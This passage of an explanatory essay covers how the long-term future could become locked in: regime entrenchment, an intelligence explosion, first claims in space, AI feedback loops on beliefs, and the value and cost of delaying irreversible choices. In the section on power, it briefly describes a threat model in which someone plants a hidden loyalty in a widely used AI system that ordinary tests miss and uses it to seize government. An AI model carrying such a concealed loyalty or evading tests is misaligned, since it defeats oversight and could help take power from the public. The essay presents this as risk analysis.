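In general, if *q*ₙ is the risk at stage *n* and no stage is certain to be fatal, the chance of lasting forever is above zero exactly when the sum *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + … is finite. In the halving case the risks add up to 40%, so the chance of ever losing power can't be more than 40%. But the sum can be infinite even if the risk keeps falling. If the risk at stage *n* is 20% divided by *n*, the sum grows without limit and the regime eventually falls. It would still have a 54% chance of surviving ten stages, which is more than 10,000 years and would hardly differ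 from permanence for anyone living under it.

MacAskill gives reasons why the risks might fall. Leaders who set up surveillance to stop terrorists from making bioweapons could also use it against their rivals, and superintelligent advisers could tell them how to stay in power. Their control might also widen over time, from holding office to fixing particular laws.

He cites a long history of purges as evidence that people would try. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people. Such cases are good evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves, but weak evidence that the risks ever had a finite sum. In Sandberg's model of dictators, the chance of losing power falls at first and later rises again. The argument therefore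 depends on AI changing the historical pattern.

MacAskill also thinks the process may have begun long ago. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, with changes, for more than two centuries. If the United States built superintelligent AI first, and AI-run institutions then enforced those values, the founders would have steered the very distant future without any technology for doing so.

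### Power in an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that it would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI does a large share of the work, overall research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate.

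MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others, because a small lead could become decisive if growth keeps accelerating. If a rival follows the same path as the leader one year behind, and capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable. But if capability is proportional to 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of years before the curve would become vertical, the ratio grows. It is 1.2 five years before that point, 2 one year before, and 11 about five weeks before.

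The leader's progress could not accelerate forever, and once it slowed, the rival would start to catch up. A technical lead alone therefore does not close the window for choosing. The leader would have to use it to gain something more durable, such as control of the rival's weapons or chip supply, while the gap was still large. Some leaders might not try, and others might not succeed before the gap narrowed.

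Power could also pass to a small group within a country. *Here Are The Pathways*, an informal taxonomy on the discussion site LessWrong that its author calls slightly outdated, lists *AI-enabled coups* as one of several routes to lock-in. In its example, someone with access to the training of a widely used AI system gives it a hidden loyalty that appears only in particular situations, so ordinary tests miss it. Once the system is running important infrastructure, that person uses it to take control of the government, and then uses AI surveillance to prevent organized opposition. Power could also move to a few firms more slowly, without a coup, if automation cut most people out of the economy while companies kept the profits.

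A reader of that post objected that concentrated power needn't be bad if whoever holds it has good values. That is true, but MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictatorship would also prevent people with different moral views from making bargains that suit them all.

Even leaders with good intentions would have little time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might help, but people would still think at the same speed, and many institutions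 have fixed schedules. During the COVID pandemic, the American drug regulator had to give 15 days' notice of an advisory meeting on vaccines.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that some agreements are feasible only before AGI, including agreements to share power after it. A country that doesn't yet know whether it will win has a reason to accept terms that protect the loser, but it no longer has that reason once it has won.

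### First claims in space

Space settlement could close a window even if no one ruled the world, because the first owners of easily defended star systems might never lose them. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill considers several ways of allocating the first claims. Under a rule of finders keepers, whoever was most powerful when settlement began would keep that advantage. An auction would favour whoever was richest, and even a principled scheme would make its designers' mistakes permanent. Owners might later trade or give away some of their systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

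Launching the settlers might take little energy. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy that humans could still reach. They wanted to explain why no aliens have arrived, since any advanced civilization could do the same. They assumed a 30-gram machine able to build copies of itself from an asteroid, rockets to slow it down on arrival, launchers that were 50% efficient, and a swarm of mirrors around the Sun that turned a third of its output into usable power. With fusion rockets and a travel speed of 80% of the speed of light, six hours of the Sun's output could launch about 1.5 billion probes toward 760 million galaxies. Other designs needed between about 24 minutes and 2 hours 18 minutes of output.

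Building the swarm would take longer. The plan is to dismantle Mercury over 31 years, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels and using the power from each batch of mirrors to mine material for the next. Most of the planet would disappear in the last four years, so anyone who waited to object until much of it was gone would have very little time left.

These numbers are estimates of what physics seems to permit, and they depend heavily on the size of the machine. With a 500-ton replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as the upper limit, the launches would use the swarm's entire output for about 750 to 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg expected self-replicating machines and AI within the next few millennia, not the next few decades. MacAskill worries that settlement could follow soon after an intelligence explosion, which would require AI to speed up that schedule enormously.

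Faster probes can overtake ones that left earlier. A probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 200 years to reach a star 100 light years away. One travelling at 99% of the speed of light takes 101 years, so it could leave 98 years later and still arrive first. A hasty launch with slow probes might therefore claim very little. The window closes once someone has launched probes too fast to overtake, provided that whoever arrives first can also hold what they find. That second condition is uncertain, since past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, ended when attackers found new weapons.

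More immediately, one country could keep all others out of space. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Tom Davidson, who still works there, discuss this in a November 2026 podcast episode summarized in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026). They consider why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead, along with weapons in orbit, to stop rivals from following. The leader could also take scarce orbital slots, learn from more attempts, and start making things in space instead of launching them from Earth.

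Rivals could respond with measures such as jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to dominate space but hold back from using it. That forecast depends on the restraint of whoever is in office, and a later government might decide differently.

The United States has a large lead in space launch, but it may not last. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026) quotes SpaceX's claim to investors that it has launched more than 80% of the mass sent to orbit each year since 2023. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* estimates a chance of about 20% that China will overtake the United States in annual launches by 2030, and a higher chance by 2034 if American progress stalls. But China could lead in launches and still put much less mass into orbit, because a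 large rocket can carry far more than a small one.

### Closure that nobody plans

A future can also become hard to change because many people make ordinary choices that reinforce one another. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied this in markets with increasing returns, where a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In a simple version of his model, customers arrive one at a time, and half prefer technology A while half prefer B. Each customer chooses their favourite unless the other technology leads by at least ten users, which is enough to make switching worthwhile. Once either technology leads by ten, every later customer chooses it.

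On average, one technology takes over after 100 customers. Each technology is equally likely to win, even if one of them would have served everyone better in the long run. Stronger preferences only postpone the outcome. If people give up their preferred technology at a lead of 20 instead of 10, the takeover takes 400 customers on average. The monopoly arises even though nobody in the model wants one or has the power to impose it.

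*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that conversations with AI could lock in people's beliefs. A language model learns opinions from people, repeats them to other people, and then learns from those people in turn. Users may treat its answers as independent evidence when those answers partly consist of their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence again each time the cycle repeats.

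In one mathematical model of lock-in, an AI system and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements. The AI gives each person's reported belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight λ₂. A weight of 0.1 means counting the other party's claimed precision at a tenth of its value. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone eventually finds the right answer, but if it is greater than 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong one. With 100 people, the group recovers from its errors when both weights are 0.09 (a product of 0.81) but not when both are 0.11 (a product of 1.21).

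In a simulation, Qiu and colleagues gave 100 AI agents opinions on controversial questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", which was another AI system that summarized the agents' own opinions. Over 200 rounds, their views converged near one extreme or the other on all four topics. One small language model played all the parts, so the result may reflect that model's behavior more than people's.

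They also looked for the effect in about a year of real conversations between 167,062 users and early ChatGPT models, measuring the variety of the moral, political and religious concepts that users mentioned. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When they compared each heavy user's conversations before and after such updates, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

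Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The variety of what people type into a chatbot is also only a rough guide to the variety of their beliefs, since someone might ask it about tax forms and discuss politics elsewhere. In the model, people never notice the double counting, but in practice fact-checking and independent evidence could break the loop.

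A different danger comes from AI assistants that know their users well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models this danger. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps an estimate of that person's values. The estimate lags behind the person's actual values, and the assistant's influence pulls the person back towards it. Meanwhile, the values that best suit society's circumstances drift or suddenly jump, and people try to learn from experience and from their neighbours.

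Leaving out the neighbours and random changes, their equations give a simple result for steady drift. A person's values trail behind circumstances by

(*v* / *w*) × (1 + α / λ),

where *v* is the speed of the drift, *w* is how fast the person learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. With α at 0.4 and λ at 0.1, the person trails five times as far behind as someone with no assistant. If λ rises to 0.8, the factor falls to 1.5. The person need not notice anything wrong. In the model, people keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even when both are out of touch with the world.

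Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment of a fixed strength risks locking in values, and that a more adaptive kind may be better. In the simple case above, though, values still change as fast as circumstances do, but with a delay. They become locked in only if the assistant stops updating. The model also treats the values that suit current conditions as the target, so an assistant that slowed the spread of a cruel new norm would count as a failure. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making an ethical claim, since resisting a social change is sometimes morally necessary.

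Some evidence on persuasion also suggests that AI could work against entrenchment. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. An AI system that can talk people out of firmly held views could help keep a society open, depending on what its makers train it to do.

### Noticing in time

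In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to all of these processes. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows enough about its effects then to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

In Arthur's model, when technology A leads technology B by 25 users to 20, A already has a 75% chance of winning, but the lead looks like chance and nobody has used either one for long. A government could restore even odds by persuading five newcomers to choose B. When A leads by 500, everyone can see that it has won, and the government would have to persuade almost 500 newcomers before anyone chose B unprompted.

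Escape velocity is even harder to spot, because a government that secures its position for 10 years looks much like any other strong government. It has reached escape velocity only if it will then be in a better position to secure the next 20, and that depends on technology that may not exist yet. People would also disagree about the evidence, because the same measures can prevent a catastrophe and entrench a ruler.

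Waiting for proof that a window is closing is a poor policy, but acting without proof is also risky. An early rule could lock in the wrong thing, or make permanent an arrangement that would have changed by itself. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and decisions that are easy to correct later, which helps only while such options exist.

### When it might happen

Most timing estimates are for AGI, which would speed up many of these processes without completing any of them. In 2025 MacAskill cited forecasts on the website Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. In a short summary of his Forethought essay *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. After that, he expects many ways of making values last to arrive in quick succession.

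Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on what counts as AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in February 2025 the Metaculus community's median forecast for the first general AI system was mid-2030. To count, a system would have to pass a range of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a different standard: the system must outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. But the Metaculus figures that MacAskill cites also leave a 23% chance that AGI comes after 2045 or not at all, and a 10% chance that it doesn't come this century.

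Even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2045, that would leave too little time for the 25 years of study and 10 years of persuasion in the world convention example. But the decisive events could come years after AGI arrives, or never, and MacAskill thinks a sufficiently determined group may already be able to reach escape velocity.

His estimate that the variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century allows for all this uncertainty. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, so the variance is 2,500. If there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles which it will be, and otherwise the odds stay the same, the expected variance falls by a third. It also falls by a third if this century is certain to move the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other. The estimate is therefore compatible with either a chance of total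 lock-in or a certain shift that is large but incomplete.

MacAskill's estimate is a judgement, not a calculation. He thinks that AGI is likely this century, that it would probably concentrate power, and that people who can entrench themselves usually try. He adds that whoever got to space first would keep what they had there by default, even without trying. Someone who doubts any of these claims should expect a smaller reduction.

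### The objection that effects wash out

Many people who care about the distant future doubt that anyone can improve it except by preventing extinction. They say the effects of other actions will fade over time. Conquerors, prophets and lawmakers have tried to shape the future, and later events have undone or transformed most of what they did.

The objection is strong if effects fade at a steady rate. Suppose a reform loses a tenth of its remaining influence every century. However long civilization lasts, the reform's total influence is no greater than ten centuries at full strength. But if there is also a 1% chance that the reform never fades, and civilization lasts a million centuries, that chance adds the equivalent of 10,000 centuries at full strength, a thousand times as much as the rest. The argument therefore depends on whether permanence has a realistic probability, and a history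 of fading effects can't settle that if technology is about to remove the causes of fading. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that technology is about to remove those causes, which were that past rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and faced rivals and inventions they hadn't foreseen.

He also denies that extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling this part of the universe. Preventing extinction therefore mostly affects who lives here, not whether anyone does. Thinking it very important requires believing that human civilization would be better than its replacements, which the sceptics say nobody can judge. The same goes for AI takeover, since AI systems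 that overthrew humanity would probably build their own civilization.

This reply answers only sceptics who make an exception for extinction or AI takeover. Those who make no exceptions can accept that the effects of this century's events may last for millions of years and still ask how anyone could know which events to prevent. For example, even if a dominant China and a dominant United States would lead to very different distant futures, people alive today may not be able to tell which would be better after a million years of change.

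## What waiting is worth and what it costs

People who can't tell whether an irreversible event would make the distant future better or worse may still be able to postpone it until they know more. In the 1970s economists worked out when postponing a choice is worthwhile, and their reasoning can be used to weigh the benefits of reflection against its drawbacks.

### Option value

Suppose a government could build a dam that would flood a wild canyon. Its advisers estimate that the dam is worth slightly more than the canyon, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours building, but they don't know how much later generations will value wild places. If the government waits ten years and learns that people care little about the canyon, it can still build the dam, but if it builds now and later learns that they care a great deal, it can't bring the canyon back.

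Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that a decision of this kind should count the value of keeping the choice open in the canyon's favor. The economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year. Economists call this option value, or more precisely quasi-option value. It comes from being able to act on information that arrives later, so even a government that doesn't mind risk should count it. The dam has to be worth more than waiting and then choosing, which is harder than being worth more than a canyon preserved forever. A sufficiently profitable dam would still be worth building now.

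According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the result holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. Waiting has no option value if nobody expects to learn anything.

### A choice between two constitutions

Suppose humanity must choose permanently between two constitutions, each equally likely to be the right one. The right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.2. Choosing now has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If a period of reflection would identify the right constitution 80% of the time, choosing afterwards has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

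But a catastrophe might destroy everything during the wait. If the total risk of that is *R*, waiting is worth (1 − *R*) × 0.84, which is more than 0.6 as long as *R* is below 28.6%. Spread evenly, that limit is about 0.67% a year over 50 years, or about 0.034% a year (1 in 3,000) over 1,000 years.

If reflection is right with probability *a* and the wrong constitution is worth *w*, the highest acceptable risk is

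(*a* − ½)(1 − *w*) / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*w*).

| Accuracy of reflection | Value of wrong option | Value of choosing now | Value after reflection | Highest acceptable total risk | Per year over 50 years | Per year over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% | 1.0% | 0.051% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 28.6% | 0.67% | 0.034% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 11.8% | 0.25% | 0.013% |
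| 50% | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 13.0% | 0.28% | 0.014% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 3.1% | 0.062% | 0.003% |

If reflection leads to the right constitution only 60% of the time, it justifies less than half as much risk. If the wrong constitution is worth 0.9, choosing well gains little, and even a 4% risk is too much. If people are already 70% sure that A is right, choosing it now is worth 0.76, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 28.6% to 9.5%.

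*For A Deep Reflection* stresses that the stakes are large because future people could turn a mostly empty universe into a happy one. But multiplying the value of both constitutions by a trillion would not change any percentage in the table. Large stakes help justify the effort of reflecting, but they also make a catastrophe during the wait proportionally worse.

The calculation assumes that nobody else ends the wait by choosing first, and that those who finally choose will follow the results of the reflection. If there is a one-in-four chance that they ignore the results and pick at random, waiting is worth 0.78, and the highest acceptable risk is 23%.

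### Receding galaxies and catastrophes at home

Delay wastes resources even if nothing goes wrong, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars, that each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Those computers could simulate about 10³⁸ people at once, so each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives. Even if only biological humans counted, with 10 billion around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

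Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small fraction of their resources. If those resources were usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of them. The meaning of "astronomical waste" has since shifted. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers such as Carl Shulman use it for what humanity would lose by going extinct.

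Ord estimates that each year of delay loses "about one part in five billion" of the future's value. The AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses about one part in a billion. At Christiano's higher rate, a thousand-year reflection would lose a millionth of the future's value. In the example of the two constitutions, this loss alone would outweigh the benefit of reflection only after more than 300 million years.

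Humanity could not safely spend 10 million years waiting on Earth. If natural existential risk stayed at Ord's figure of about 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving that long, unless it learned to prevent natural disasters. It would have about a 37% chance of surviving a million years, the longest reflection MacAskill has suggested.

Human-made risks shorten the acceptable wait much further. Toby Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, or about 0.18% a year if spread evenly. At that rate, humanity could reflect for about 185 years before the cumulative risk reached 28.6%. AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total, so the acceptable wait would be longer for a civilization that had safely postponed advanced AI.

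But some of the risk humanity faces while it waits would remain if it chose now. Adopting a constitution wouldn't stop an asteroid, and it might not stop an engineered pandemic. Suppose the next 50 years carry a 30% risk if humanity waits and a 10% risk if it chooses now. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.84, or 0.59, and choosing now is worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Waiting is still better, even though its risk is above 28.6%.

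### People who die during the wait

About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could cure disease and ageing, postponing it would mean that many people died who could have been saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to build superintelligent AI if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares the decision to choosing whether and when to have risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition.

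His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, people keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live for another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies. With a probability *x* of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

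which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This comparison leaves out the possibility of waiting for a safer launch, so Bostrom adds safety research that steadily reduces the risk. The best delay in years is then

*t* = (1 / *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk if the launch happens today, *r* is how fast research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best policy is to launch immediately.

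Suppose the model starts with a 50% risk that launching kills everyone. If research cuts that risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 19%. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is 3.9 years. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the added safety.

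Bostrom also considers how the answer changes if people discount the future, dislike risk or expect a better life after the launch. Long delays are usually best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. He expects research to be most productive once developers have a system they can study directly, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or perhaps a few years. He argues that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people.

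The formula greatly overstates how many people would die in the first few years of waiting. At a death rate of 1/40, 2.5% of the population would die each year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of roughly 8 billion people. That rate will rise as the people now alive grow older.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper, which he reads as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence. He finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's model is supposed to protect the interests of people like Häggström, but it does so only if its estimates of the risk and the medical benefits are roughly right.

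The harm from waiting also depends on what humanity postpones. In Bostrom's model, none of the medical benefits of superintelligence arrive until launch. In Ord's version of the long reflection, progress continues in most areas, so doctors could use new treatments while humanity delayed settling space or adopting a permanent constitution. If humanity can keep those choices open only by postponing superintelligence itself, people alive today may lose a great deal.

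Medical progress could also make waiting less deadly. Bostrom imagines a case where people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Fifty years of safety research would then expose living people to about as much risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. Longer lives would make a long reflection easier to accept, but they might also help rulers keep power.

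### Existing people and future people

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth millions of years of delay, but in a 2026 paper he usually recommends waiting only a few years. The difference comes mainly from whose interests he counts. The 2003 paper takes an impersonal view, which counts the lives of everyone who might exist, while the 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, which gives priority to people who exist already or will exist whatever anyone decides.

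Suppose a one-year delay reduces the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On an impersonal view, the delay saves 1% of the future and loses about one five-billionth of it, so the gain is 50 million times the loss. On a person-affecting view, each living person's chance of survival rises by one percentage point, but some people die during the year. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, 2.5% would die and the delay would not be worthwhile. At the actual rate of about 0.8%, the gain and loss are nearly equal.

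Bostrom had already explained the disagreement in 2003. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive, a disaster he thought comparable in scale to poverty or disease. The absence of future generations doesn't add to the harm, because people who never exist aren't deprived of anything. But if some living people might live to enjoy a vastly better future, they have a strong reason to want technology to arrive quickly as well as safely.

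Better forecasts wouldn't settle this, because people who hold the two views can agree on the risks and death rates and still recommend different dates. Many people also care about both groups. A grandmother might gain from an early launch but prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the question from an impersonal perspective too, but set this aside to keep the paper from growing. His short delays are therefore not a recommendation about what humanity should do, all things considered.

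### Deals that depend on not knowing

Option value assumes that the same choices will still be available after waiting. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, in discussing how to share power after AGI, that some agreements are possible only while the parties are uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from a contract while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but after it strikes they have nothing left to insure. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses this analogy to argue for making some deals about the world after AGI early, even though they may be hard to reverse.

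In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining decisive dominance. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both countries care about orders of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each would therefore accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, and an equal division would give each 5,000.

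The gain from agreeing shrinks as it becomes clearer which country is likely to win. At even odds, the two countries need only 200 units between them to be as well off as if they had gambled, so the gain is 98% of the total. If one country has a 90% chance of winning, the gain falls to 60%, and at 99% it is less than 9%. An equal split is acceptable to both only while each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. Neither can predict which way the odds will move, but a shift away from 50–50 reduces the gain more than an equal shift towards it increases the gain, so on average delay makes a deal less valuable.

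All of this depends on how the parties value resources. If both wanted as much as possible, so that 10,000 units were worth twice as much as 5,000, sharing would give them no advantage over gambling. A government that wanted to spread its ideology across every available star might value resources this way. The example also divides the whole future between two countries and leaves nothing for anyone else, although everyone else might get nothing from the race either.

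Individuals could make similar deals. Suppose Annie and Bob will each receive either 100 units of wealth or 10, with equal chances, and Bob dislikes risk but Annie doesn't. If Bob promises her 30 units in the good case and she promises him 8 in the bad case, they both prefer the deal to no deal. People could also bet on the results of moral inquiry. Someone who would be far more motivated to do good if moral facts existed could bet that they do, receiving extra resources if an agreed AI arbiter later concluded that they exist and giving some up if it concluded that they don't.

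People may make such deals before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Someone who sold a claim to a distant star might make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

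Forethought therefore proposes several safeguards. People might have to show on a test that they understood a deal before making it. Courts or AI arbiters could later cancel deals that were unwise given what people could have known at the time, but not deals that merely turned out badly. A cap could prevent anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual share of future resources, and separate rules could stop the winners from using those resources to build weapons or cause other serious harms. Governments could also limit agreements to 20 years or so, but they might then race to gain the stronger position before renegotiating.

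These safeguards would preserve much of the option value that early deals would otherwise use up. A power-sharing treaty also settles less than a permanent constitution, because each side could keep reflecting on what to do with its share. But a permanent division would still lock in how resources are split, and if reflection later persuaded everyone that the split was unjust, they might be unable to change it.

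### Whether reflection improves values

In the example of the two constitutions, reflection was right 80% of the time. Nobody has measured the real figure. The main reason to think it is better than chance is past moral change, such as the abolition of slavery and the extension of the vote to women and the poor.

But people who judge history by their present values will see progress wherever earlier values moved towards their own. A society that had become crueller might also look back on its gentler ancestors as naive, so agreement with the present is weak evidence of improvement. Stronger evidence would be that people changed their minds for reasons that should have counted by their old standards too, such as learning what slavery was really like or noticing that their arguments for it were inconsistent.

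It is also unclear how much of this progress came from reflection. Aristotle knew of contemporaries who thought slavery was contrary to nature, but most societies took another two thousand years to abolish it. Abolition also depended on wars, revolts, economic change and campaigns by people who had been enslaved. If their involvement was essential, the success of a long reflection may depend more on who takes part than on how long it lasts.

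Another difficulty is that ideal reflection may not have a single result. Philosophers often ask what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had more time, but there are many ways to improve someone's thinking. One version of a person might spend a century reading philosophy and another caring for the sick, and each might conclude that the other had lost touch with what matters. If half of all reasonable ways of reflecting led to constitution A and half to B, choosing between those ways would be another coin toss, though the people who had reflected might still be very confident in the result.

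Reflection could even make matters worse, for instance if persuasive people or biased AI advisers gradually misled everyone. At 40% accuracy, choosing after reflection is worth 0.52, less than the 0.6 from tossing a coin at the start. A society that couldn't tell whether its reflection was going well wouldn't know to ignore the conclusions.

Still, reflection can be useful without reaching a unique answer. Suppose there are four constitutions, two worth 1 and two worth 0.2. Choosing among them at random is worth 0.6 on average. If every reasonable way of reflecting ruled out the two bad ones but didn't settle which of the others to choose, picking either of those at random would be worth 1. The argument for waiting therefore depends on people agreeing about what to avoid, which may be easier than agreeing on what is best.

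If people's values continue to differ however long they think, there may be no constitution that is right for everyone. Each group could still find out what it wanted, but the groups would have to bargain over the final choice. Forethought accepts that moral questions are rarely settled firmly enough to compel agreement, and hopes that trusted AI arbiters might change that.

Researchers could look for evidence about this before humanity commits to centuries of reflection. They could adapt Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's test for drift, giving the same arguments in different orders to groups of people, or AI systems, with different starting values and seeing how far their conclusions converged. Agreement might only mean that they shared a bias. But if their conclusions depended heavily on the order of the arguments, humanity would have less reason to risk a catastrophe to reach one of them.

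## Why a promise to wait is hard to keep

A person who decides that waiting is worthwhile can wait, but a promise by humanity would have to be kept by about 200 governments, the companies and armies under them, and successors who have not yet taken office or been born. No court has authority over the governments, and none of them can stop a later one from reversing its decision. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives similar reasons why rivals fail to make bargains that would suit them all: the anarchy of world politics, the absence of the rule of law, and the inability of one Congress to bind another.

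Announcing an intention to wait doesn't help much either. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows that a rival may learn nothing from a statement that requires no sacrifice, because a government that plans to break its word benefits from saying the same thing as one that plans to keep it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders had expected Russia to bluster, and the warning hardly changed their minds.

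### Plans that stop being best

A sincere promise can also fail, even if the person who made it remains in office and wants the same things. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best when made is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with a flood plain. The government prefers that nobody build there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. But once people have built houses, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams.

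Patents have a similar problem. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage them to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it.

Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment is

*u* = *u*\* + λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*),

where *u*\* is its natural rate, *x* is inflation, *x*ᵉ is the inflation people expect, and λ is the effect of a surprise. Say the natural rate is 5%, and the government finds surprise inflation worth its cost until inflation reaches 4%. If people believed a promise of zero inflation, the government would break it to create jobs. They therefore expect 4%, and the country gets 4% inflation with unemployment still at 5%. A government that could not break its promise would have the same unemployment and no inflation.

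People's behavior today depends on what they expect later policymakers to do. By the time those policymakers choose, that behavior is in the past, so they have no reason to take account of it. The problem arises even though these policymakers consider the whole future at every step. Stokey (2003) writes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result surprised economists because it occurs even in a society of identical households with identical tastes, where nobody has conflicting goals.

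A ban on settling space could fail in the same way as the flood plain policy. Governments might announce that they will never recognize a settlement founded during the long reflection. But if a million people were living on Mars anyway, evicting them would be cruel and expensive, and recognizing their claims might be the best remaining choice. Anyone who expected recognition would have a reason to go early. Kydland and Prescott's remedy for the flood plain is a law against building there, which works because a government has authority over the builders.

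### Binding oneself and binding others

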